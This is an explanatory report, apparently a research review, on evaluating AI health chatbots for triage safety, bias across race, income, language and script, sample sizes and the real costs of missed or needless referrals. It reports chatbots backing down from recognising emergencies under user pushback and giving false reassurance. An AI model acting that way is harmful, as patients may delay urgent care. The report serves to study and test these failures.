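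*ELICITED* also compares the confidence models reported when they badly underrated a patient's urgency with the confidence they reported when they were correct. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they were severely wrong, which makes low confidence a more plausible trigger for human review. Such a trigger would still not catch every error, because these two models were less confident only on average.

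In January, ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared replies to the same vignette, confidence did not predict accuracy. A developer who wants to route uncertain cases to a nurse has to test whether confidence predicts accuracy for the specific model version, in the same format that patients will use.

### Real people using chatbots

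*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of what people do with a chatbot's advice. The study ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had one chatbot to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

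When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models did fairly well. With people in between, much of that performance disappeared:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

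No group using a chatbot named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right level of care in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

Information was lost both before and after the models suggested conditions. Participants did not describe everything in the scenario, which helps to explain why a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, when the models alone averaged 95%. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

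Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to see how this happened. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the participant added more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which kept the model from considering anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

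A model's own score is a poor guide to what its users will decide. But the chatbots did not lead people to choose a lower level of care than they would have chosen anyway. GPT-4o users judged their cases slightly more urgent than the control group did, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 600 responses per group, the study could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

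The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. A person in pain may describe it better than someone reading about it, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether the people using them would do better too. The participants all spoke English and lived in a country with free healthcare, so the study provides little evidence about users who would have to pay for the care a chatbot recommends.

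Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, whereas real people varied. A ten-point increase in the simulated score corresponded to an increase of only two to three points in the real score. The simulated patients that Verily used to test its assistant may have been better, but only a comparison with real people could show that.

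Clinicians may also be poor judges of how well a conversation works for the patient, so evaluators who want to know whether users understand the advice have to ask the users. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians and non-clinicians rated how well two language-model triage tools interacted with patients. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other, so clinicians' ratings hardly predicted non-clinicians' ratings.

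### What each format can show

| Format | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Whether the model can rank the urgency of a complete description, and whether details such as race change its choice | Whether it would raise urgency unasked, ask questions or express the advice clearly |
| Free text | What advice a patient would read, in what order and with what warnings | What happens after the first reply, unless the test continues |
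| Simulated patient | Whether the model asks the questions that bring out a danger sign | How real people describe symptoms, misread advice or give up |
| Real user | What people decide after the conversation, compared with what they would have decided without it | What sick people do, if the participants are only imagining the illness |

For the pregnant woman with the headache, a forced-choice test would show whether the model can identify that her symptoms need hospital care. A free-text test would show whether its answer includes that advice when she has asked about snacks. A test with a simulated patient who mentions only the headache would show whether the model's replies include a question about her vision. Only a test with real people would show whether women in her position read the warning and go to the hospital.

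Evaluators learn most by running the same cases in more than one format. If a coach picks the right letter but its written reply only suggests calling a doctor, it has identified the emergency but expressed it badly, so its developers should work on how it words and orders its advice. If it picks the wrong letter but writes that the patient should go to hospital, as GPT-5.2 did with the asthma case, the forced-choice score overstates the danger to users. If both are wrong, the coach has probably failed to identify the emergency, which better wording will not fix.

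Tests with people are the most expensive, so they can cover only a few scenarios. Evaluators should choose cases where the coach's written advice is correct but easy to miss, since a test with users adds little when the advice is plainly wrong. They also need a control group without the coach to tell whether people stayed home because of the coach or would have done so anyway.

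## Testing whether the errors fall harder on underserved patients

A single error rate for all users can hide a coach that works badly for a small group. Suppose a coach misses 3% of all emergencies, and a tenth of all emergencies happen to people who write in Hausa. The coach could be missing 21% of their emergencies and only 1% of everyone else's.

Evaluators look for such gaps in two ways. In a paired test, they change only one detail of a case and see whether the advice changes. They could submit the pregnant woman's message about snacks and her headache twice, once with the sentence "I have no insurance" and once without it. In a group comparison, they collect conversations from real users, decide what care each person needed, and compare error rates across groups.

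A paired test can show that a detail caused a change, because nothing else differed, but not how often real users get bad advice. A group comparison measures the errors people actually encounter but does not explain them. If a coach misses more emergencies among uninsured people, for example, this may be because they write shorter messages or have different illnesses.

Comparing groups also requires a reference answer for every user. Medical records are a poor source of these answers because they contain no hospital diagnosis for someone who never reached a hospital. The review *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes algorithms that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness and under-triaged Black patients, whose costs were lower because they had had less access to care. The review also found little quantitative data on the outcomes of digital triage for low-income and ethnic minority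 patients, so most of the evidence comes from paired tests.

### Labels for race, income, insurance and housing

The largest paired test is by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They generated 500 emergency department cases and gave each one to nine models in 24 versions, one without a label and 23 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models' answers covered whether the case was urgent, what tests and treatment it needed, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 had 1,000 cases, 32 versions of each and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

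In the 2024 data, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender made the models rate the case as urgent more often, by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers analysed each model separately, only two of the nine showed a significant effect on urgency. Income had a clearer effect on testing. The models recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

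The largest effects were on mental health. In the published version, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. One of the 2024 cases was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. At least five of the nine models added a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled Black, unhoused or gay, though two physicians saw no reason for one. An evaluator who checked only the urgency rating would have missed these added assessments.

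Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, counted changes in each direction separately. They took 352 real visits to a children's emergency department, added one phrase at a time, and told the models to ignore social details when choosing a level on the Emergency Severity Index. These are the results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared with its answer when no phrase was added:

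| Phrase added | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Mentioning commercial insurance lowered the urgency more often than mentioning that a child was uninsured, so the "uninsured" row alone doesn't show that the model takes uninsured children less seriously. Because adding almost any phrase changed some answers, each label needs to be compared with its opposite as well as with the plain case.

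Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its answer in 41% of cases across all the phrases. Some of the phrases, such as arrival by ambulance, could be a fair reason to rate a child higher. About half of the changes went in each direction, so the model's average shift was less than a hundredth of a level.

Aljohani and colleagues also included two checks that every paired test should have. They ran each model five times on the same cases and excluded one that gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, because its random variation would have looked like bias. They also added phrases that ought to change the answer, such as a seizure on arrival, because a model that ignored every added phrase would pass a bias test perfectly. Their own fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer for only 5% of the social and contextual phrases, but raised the urgency every time they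 added a seizure.

Newer commercial models also respond to signs of poverty. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three of them the same symptoms: two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots. Gemini 3.5 Flash advised the emergency room in 23% of replies when the patient mentioned living in one of the "nicer postcodes", and in 73% when the patient was uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 63% of replies when the patient was privately insured and in 100% when the patient was uninsured. GPT-5.4-mini varied less, between 87% and 100%.

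Gemini's advice also changed when only the patient's US postal code changed. It recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of replies for poor areas and 63.7% for rich ones. None of its 2,100 explanations mentioned cost, income or place, so reading them would not have exposed the difference. Telling the model to ignore where patients live cut the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 5.8.

The reference answer determines whether this is under-triage of the rich or over-triage of the poor. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment in everyone, because they can mean raised pressure in the skull. On that view, the replies that kept better-off patients away from the emergency room were wrong. But the study used only one case, and no panel of clinicians set the correct level of care, so it is weak evidence about which patients are less safe. It is still good evidence that irrelevant details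 change the advice.

### Spelling and style

People also reveal who they are by how they write. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered cancer patients' messages and health questions from Reddit in nine ways without changing the medical facts. Some changes added typos and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience with computers. Others made the tone uncertain or dramatic, or altered the patient's gender. The study then asked four models whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. It subtracted the variation that came from asking a model the same question again.

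| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed either way | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all changes | +7.3 points | +4.1 points |
| Dramatic or slangy language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| All lower case | +6.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Typos | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. That figure counts changes in both directions. Wrong advice to stay home rose by about four percentage points, which is still serious because overall accuracy did not change and so would not have revealed the problem. Typos made the advice less stable but only slightly less safe, while slang had the largest effect.

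The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a small language model classified their replies. Typos and stray spaces also imitate limited English poorly. Patients who speak little English may use a word from another language, choose a vaguer word or leave out the symptom that is hardest to name.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the case changed. Overall, the models recommended self-management less often than clinicians did. A model can therefore be more cautious than a doctor on average and still become less cautious when a patient writes informally.

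### Language and script

The language of a message can change a model's triage advice even when its severity rating barely changes. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly the same headache case in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of replies in both English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish, and none in Hindi or Japanese. Its severity scores were almost identical across languages, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10.

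The model seems to have inferred the patient's country from the language. When Wong added that the patient was in the United States, the rate rose to 73% in Hindi and 97% in Chinese. When an English message placed the patient in Mumbai, the rate fell from 30% to zero. A Hindi speaker in California who does not say where she is may therefore get advice meant for another health system. A product can avoid this by asking where the user is.

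Translation can also raise urgency ratings. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that when the researchers translated scenarios rated "medium" in English, the model rated 51.5% of them "high". In a clinic's message queue, that would put people ahead of others who need help sooner.

Real messages give a more complicated picture. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation in India. Many people there type their language in Latin letters, as 82% of the Hindi writers in the sample did. The models had to classify each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or lacking enough information. These are the averages for the four best models:

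| True label and model's answer | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, recognised | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, called not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, called insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency, called an emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The models did worse overall on messages in Latin letters, and Khullar and colleagues estimate that this could cause nearly two million extra errors across the organisation's users. But most of the extra errors were not false reassurance. The models wrongly told fewer of these writers that they had no emergency, and more often answered that they lacked information. The danger then depends on whether the product asks a follow-up question, which may rescue the patient, or gives a generic reply, which may leave her at home.

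The two groups of writers may also have had different problems, so Khullar and colleagues added a paired test. They translated 453 existing health prompts into both scripts, and the models still scored 5.4 points lower on the Latin-script versions. This showed that script was at least part of the cause of the errors real users faced in the group comparison.

A fix can raise a model's overall score and still make it miss more emergencies. When GPT-4o rewrote every message in cleaner native script before classifying it, its overall score on messages in Latin letters rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Rewriting only the messages it had first called unclear instead raised the share to 69.3%.

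Model size can matter more than language. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. On a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful), five small models that can run offline scored 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while one large commercial model scored 2.00 and 1.75. Testing a large model in English therefore doesn't show a developer how a small one will perform in Hausa at a rural clinic. The set has only 12 questions in each language, three of which describe emergencies.

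The two Hausa speakers who scored the replies agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm. One counted garbled replies to emergencies as harmful, and the other mostly did not. The researchers decided to count them as harmful. An evaluator of false reassurance should likewise count a coach's silence as harmful.

### Patients who say less or play symptoms down

In a national survey that *CARE-Bench* cites, 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy, meaning they struggle to find and use health information. Triage tests rarely include such people. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, for example, acknowledges that it did not assess safety for people with limited literacy or a language barrier.

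*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Simulated patients, whose messages were written by a program, used a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. The tool's top-ranked result was right for 81.9% of patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% of those with limited literacy. These figures don't apply directly to triage, because choosing a drug is a different task and the patients were simulated. But they show that one tool's accuracy can fall by more than a third depending on how the patient writes.

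In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) studied a different behaviour, playing down symptoms. They tested three WhatsApp health chatbots used in Kenya, South Africa and India, including a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women. Local staff helped write simulated users who had little money, could not miss work, or lived far from a clinic. These users revealed their symptoms gradually and argued with advice they did not want.

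The chatbots often recognised the emergency and then backed down, though the user had added no medical facts. One agreed with a woman 32 weeks pregnant that her baby's reduced movements "can be normal". Another told a mother that, because it was late, her child could wait until morning. The child had an ear infection and now had a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can mean meningitis.

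People who cannot afford care have more reason to argue that they do not need it. Labeling a test patient "low-income" does not reproduce this behavior, because the patient still accepts the AI's first answer. The researchers were looking for failures and did not compare these users with richer ones, so we cannot tell from their examples how much larger the risk is for poor patients.

### Why equal treatment of labels does not mean equal safety

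Swapping labels often produces no significant difference, as in the test of ChatGPT Health. Even a very large test that found no difference would show only that the coach treats the same message the same way whatever the label, but underserved patients write different messages from other patients.

Suppose a coach's advice does not depend on race or income. It misses 2% of emergencies that patients describe fully and 20% of those they describe vaguely. If one group describes 10% of its emergencies vaguely, the coach misses 3.8% of that group's emergencies. If another group describes half of its emergencies vaguely, the coach misses 11%. A test that changes only the race or income stated in each case would not detect this gap.

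People also differ in how ill they are when they ask. Suppose the coach misses 5% of emergencies in every group, and 10 in 1,000 users with a regular doctor have an emergency, compared with 30 in 1,000 users who put off care because of cost. The coach then misses an average of 0.5 emergencies per 1,000 users in the first group and 1.5 in the second. An evaluator should therefore report missed emergencies per 1,000 users as well as the share of emergencies missed.

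The same advice can also lead to different care. If two men are told to see their doctor tomorrow, the insured one may get an appointment while the uninsured one stays home.

### How many cases each group needs

Testing for these gaps takes many emergencies from each group. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a coach misses fewer than 5% of one group's emergencies, and the coach misses none of n cases. The exact 95% interval runs from zero up to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With 45 cases the upper limit is 7.9%, and it first drops below 5% at 72. Each miss raises the number required:

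| Misses observed | Urgent cases needed for an upper limit below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 110 |
| 2 | 142 |

Seventy-two urgent cases is a minimum, and a good coach will often fail a test of that size. A coach with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 23% chance of handling 72 cases without a miss. To give that coach about an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs roughly 310 urgent cases and can allow up to eight misses.

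*MATRI* (2026) tested a maternal health assistant on 45 immediate emergencies in each of three languages. The assistant failed to escalate none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. This apparent trend may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the Assamese rate, 1.4% to 18.3%, overlaps the English one, and a difference as large as three against none would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The assistant also gave too low an urgency to some emergencies that it did escalate. Counting those as well, it under-triaged five emergencies in English, seven in Hindi and six in Assamese.

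Showing that two groups differ takes more cases than checking one group against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, an evaluator needs about 435 urgent cases in each group. If 1% of conversations are emergencies, collecting even 72 urgent cases takes about 7,200 conversations per group. *AI Triage in Primary Care* points out that older people who also face a language barrier may be at greater risk than people in only one of those groups. Each such combination needs its own sample.

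The 72 cases must also be independent, and variants of the same vignette are not. For example, an evaluator might write six emergencies, give each one 12 patient labels, and get 72 correct answers. If the coach always treats the variants of a vignette alike, the test has only six independent cases, and the true miss rate could be as high as 46%. For situations between full agreement and independence, a standard formula gives the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of cases, m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 72 answers count as about 11 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 28%.

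Wong's 30 replies per language measure how consistently the model answers one headache case, not how it handles other illnesses. *CARE-Bench* drew its 269 test messages from only 123 cases, so it resampled whole cases when calculating confidence intervals to account for messages that shared a case.

Paired tests are much more efficient than unpaired tests at finding a difference caused by one detail, because only the pairs with different outcomes matter. If a coach catches six emergencies in English but misses the same six in Hausa, and never does the reverse, the chance of a split that one-sided is about 3% if language makes no difference. A sensible plan is to use pairs to find which details change the advice, then use the larger sample to test real messages from the groups most at risk.

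### Scoring advice that a patient cannot follow

A test can also favour well-served patients through its scoring. Suppose a woman has a fever, pain in her side and burning when she urinates, and the reference answer is to see a clinician within 24–48 hours. She has no regular doctor, the free clinic next opens in nine days, and the only other place that will see her is a hospital emergency department.

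| Advice | Scored on urgency alone | Scored on what she can do |
|---|---|---|
| "See your doctor tomorrow" | Correct | Under-triage, because the first clinician she can see is nine days away |
| "Go to the emergency department today" | Over-triage | Correct, because no one else can see her in time |
| "If you can't get an appointment by tomorrow, go to the emergency department" | Correct | Correct |

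To score this way, the evaluator gives each test patient a short access record that lists the nearest places that would see her, their opening hours and charges, and how she would travel. A simulated patient reveals these facts only when the coach asks. The evaluator works out the earliest care she could get by following the coach's advice and compares that with the reference answer. If the coach never asked and its advice is impossible to follow, the evaluator counts an error, even though the coach named the right level of care.

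The results should report both scores, because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. A coach that fails on urgency has misjudged the illness. If it fails only on access, it needs to ask about doctors, money and transport, or to have information about local services.

Access should change where and how a patient gets care, but it should never make an emergency less urgent. Mittal and colleagues' chatbot made that mistake when it let a mother wait until morning because it was late at night. For less urgent problems, sending an uninsured patient to the emergency room can be right, since American emergency departments must treat people regardless of ability to pay. Wong accepts this argument but objects to a model that guesses a patient's access from a postal code without saying so, because the guess may be wrong and the patient has no chance to correct it. An evaluator can test for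 this by giving two patients the same postal code, one with a regular doctor and one without, and checking whether the coach asks about access before giving them different advice.

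## What happens after the advice: the harm of each error

To measure how much harm a coach causes, an evaluator has to follow its users after the conversation ends and record whether they took its advice, how long they waited, whether they reached a clinic, and what the trip cost them.

### Whether people act on reassurance

People seem to believe inaccurate AI answers about as readily as they believe doctors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site, and asked four physicians to rate the answers. In one experiment, 96 adults read a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing who had written which. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones. When they imagined being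 the patient, they rated their likelihood of following the advice at 3.85 out of 5 for inaccurate AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some answers labeled inaccurate may have been harmless, because an answer got that label if one physician accepted it and the other three said "maybe". Some of the doctors' posts were hasty and full of typing errors, which probably made the AI look better by comparison.

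Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge chatbot replies about five common complaints. These are the shares who judged the inaccurate reply to be accurate:

| Complaint | Judged the inaccurate reply accurate |
|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% |
| Rash | 21.7% |
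| Child with high fever | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% |

People were worst at spotting bad advice about the pregnant woman's headache with disturbed vision, and next worst with chest pain. People probably know from experience what helps heartburn, but few have lived through a stroke or pre-eclampsia. However, there was only one inaccurate reply per complaint, so the ranking may reflect how each reply was worded. No clinician checked which replies were accurate, and participants reported only what they would do. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Self-rated health literacy made no clear difference to trust, but only six participants said they lacked confidence in understanding health information.

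Surveys cover real decisions but rely on memory. In the Gallup survey that Raynes and Maese describe, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% still saw a provider and that 19% thought AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor. The 14% figure is better evidence of the advice's effect, because Gallup asked about a provider people would otherwise have seen. People in KFF's poll who did not follow up may never have meant to see anyone.

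### The man with double vision

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a delay in detail, apparently the same one that Draelos and colleagues mention. A 63-year-old man had spells of double vision in the days after a heart procedure. The specialist who performed it called them a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

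His symptoms came back. He already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT replied that it was, described such problems as usually temporary, and advised him to tell his doctor. He stayed home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. Scans showed no stroke, and his remaining symptoms cleared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. He went home two days later on different medication.

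The man followed ChatGPT's reply over an instruction that covered exactly this situation, which is a reason to blame the chatbot. But his specialist had also reassured him, and he had worded his question to invite a harmless answer. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the same symptoms could be a stroke, it advised immediate medical attention. An evaluator can copy this comparison by writing two versions of each test message, one worded neutrally and one worded as if by someone hoping for good news.

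Harm can also follow a question that isn't about symptoms. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on eating less salt. A health coach has many conversations like this, which a triage test would never include.

### What a delay costs

The harm of waiting depends on the illness. Mc Sharry, Baxter and colleagues (2014), in *Delay in Seeking Medical Help following Transient Ischemic Attack*, note that prompt treatment after such an attack can reduce the risk of a later stroke, so the man's day of delay put him at greater risk of a stroke, though he did not have one. The advice did no lasting damage, but it was a serious error because of the risk he ran, and an evaluator should record both the outcome and the risk.

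*Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* covers the records of 408 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital, of whom 49 (12%) did not get a diagnosis and treatment at their first contact with a physician. Because of the delay, 18 of the 49, about a third, missed a treatment that works only within a certain time. Thirteen missed early aspirin and seven missed a clot-dissolving drug that doctors must give within 4.5 hours.

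So most of the delays did not cause the patient to miss one of these treatments. The study still understates the harm of staying home, because these patients had already reached a doctor when the delay began. Someone whom a coach reassures at home still has to make the journey, and two hours of travel on bad roads can use up almost half of a 4.5-hour limit.

The evidence is stronger for severe malaria, because researchers could test a treatment that acts only during the wait for hospital care. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) cites a placebo-controlled trial in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania. Health workers gave young children a suppository of the antimalarial drug artesunate before sending them to hospital. Deaths fell by 26% overall. Among children who took more than six hours to arrive,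 deaths and permanent disability together fell by about half. The drug could have an effect that large only if the hours without treatment were causing much of the harm.

Doctors can give false reassurance too. *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke* reports an interview with a patient who had asked her general practitioner why her arm and leg kept "stopping". The doctor blamed her shingles and sent her home with tablets. If a patient can easily see a doctor, a coach's errors should be compared with that doctor's, but for a patient with no doctor, the alternative may be a relative's opinion or nothing.

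### What an unnecessary trip costs the family

The best figures on the cost of referral come from programmes in which community health workers send sick children to clinics. Nanyonjo, Bagorogoza and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral*, interviewed the caregivers of 203 referred children in rural Uganda. They added up everyone's costs, including the value of lost working time:

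| Average cost per referral, US dollars | All referred children | Children who completed the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Family's spending | 1.65 | 2.52 |
| Family's lost time | 1.43 | 2.73 |
| Health worker's time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Health facility | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Published total | 4.89 | 7.35 |

(The items add up to slightly more than the published totals.)

Families that completed the referral bore an average of $5.25, about 70% of its cost. This was roughly one day's income at the average rural household income of $125.65 a month, which Nanyonjo and colleagues used to value time. Some families paid nothing, and others paid several times the average. An earlier Ugandan study put a family's spending on a completed referral at $11.

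The caregivers said they would pay $8.25 on average for a referral, well above what they actually spent. Nanyonjo and colleagues conclude that access is a bigger obstacle than price. This may be right, but the bids were hypothetical and varied so much that a few high ones could have raised the average.

Families do not always get much for the money they spend on a referral. *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 referrals elsewhere in Uganda. Health centre staff admitted about a third of the children and sent about a fifth home without a new medicine. Most caregivers had to buy medicine at a drug shop.

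American emergency departments may still bill patients who cannot pay. Many lower-income people turn to AI because they cannot afford a doctor, so if an AI coach sends them to hospital for a cold, they face the cost they were trying to avoid.

A wasted trip may also make the family less likely to go next time. Among the Ugandan caregivers who did not complete a referral, 25% gave a closed facility as the main reason, 12% expected the medicines to have run out and 7% did not trust the facility. Those answers fit the idea that bad experiences discourage later visits. A proper test would follow families through a second referral and compare those whose first trip was useful with those whose first trip was not.

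### How many people reach care

Uganda has several estimates of referral completion, the share of people advised to seek care who reach it, and they are far apart. Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Caregivers' compliance with referral advice*, found the lowest:

| Study | What counted as completing the referral | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lal and colleagues, moderate-to-high malaria area | Referral form turned up at a government health centre | 9.3% of 2,815 |
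| Lal and colleagues, low malaria area | Referral form turned up at a government health centre | 9.9% of 1,135 |
| Nanyonjo and colleagues | Caregiver reported care at a designated health centre | 45.8% of 197 |
| Jarolimova and colleagues | Caregiver reported a visit to the local health centre | 75% of 136 |
| Jarolimova and colleagues | Caregiver reported any further care | 89% of 136 |

Part of the gap arises because Lal and colleagues counted families that lost their form or went to a private clinic as no-shows. Exaggeration by caregivers probably explains little of it, since Jarolimova and colleagues found 90% of the reported health centre visits in the centre's own registers. The programmes also differed. Jarolimova's covered only eight villages, and its health workers reported every referral by text message as they made it. Knowing that someone would check may have made them more persuasive.

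Families sometimes decide for themselves whether a referral is needed. *Low referral completion of rapid diagnostic test-negative patients* reports that under 1% of patients in Sierra Leone with a negative malaria test completed their referral. Among patients who tested positive but whom a volunteer could not treat, nearly 90% reached a health facility. If families ignore mainly the unnecessary referrals, over-triage does less harm than it would if they followed every referral.

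But Lal and colleagues found that families are poor at this. In the area with more malaria, only 15% of children with severe signs reached a government health centre, compared with 7% of those without. In the other area, severity made no clear difference. Fewer than one in six children given an artesunate suppository reached a centre, although the drug is only a first dose and these children were among the sickest. One likely reason is that they seemed better. Improvement was also the most common reason for staying home in both other Ugandan studies. A coach that recommends paracetamol along with a clinic visit could also lead parents to stay home, so it should tell them to go even if the fever drops.

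Other obstacles are unrelated to the family's judgement. *A Qualitative Exploration of the Referral Process of Children with Common Infections* lists transport, lack of money and long waits. It also cites a Nigerian study in which over 90% of caregivers did not take infants with signs of serious infection to hospital, because facilities lacked drugs or staff. *Community health workers during the Ebola outbreak* describes health workers who accompanied families, and villages that pooled money for the fare, but nobody had established how much this helped.

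Some patients are lost at each step. Matte, Ntaro and colleagues (2023), in *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care*, reviewed records of 18,430 visits to health workers in one Ugandan subcounty. The workers had recorded a danger sign in 229 children and referred 177 of them (77% in the results table, 78% in the abstract). They referred only 6 of the 15 children whose sole complaint was a cough or fast breathing. Fifty-three percent of the children received everything the protocol required, which for some included a first treatment before leaving.

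Jarolimova and colleagues studied the same programme. If 75% of the 177 referred children reached the health centre, 133 of the original 229 (58%) got there. At the 15% that Lal and colleagues found for severe signs, about 27 would have. These figures leave out every child whose danger sign the worker missed, and some of the 52 children without a recorded referral may have had one that the worker forgot to tick.

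Completing a referral does not guarantee good care either. Hetzel and colleagues followed 6,286 children with severe malaria in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda while health authorities introduced the artesunate suppository. The suppository did not improve survival in routine use. In Nigeria, 41% of the children completed the referral, and none of those the researchers monitored in hospital received the tablets that should follow the injections. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no "magic bullet" in weak health systems* concludes that a child is likely to die or suffer lasting damage unless the whole sequence of care works.

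Comparing children who completed a referral with children who did not is a poor way to measure what referral achieves. Jarolimova and colleagues found no link between completing a referral and the child getting better. The health centre may have helped little, or the children might have recovered anyway. Parents may also have taken the sickest children, who then did no better than the milder cases who stayed at home.

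### Treating infants whose families cannot accept hospital

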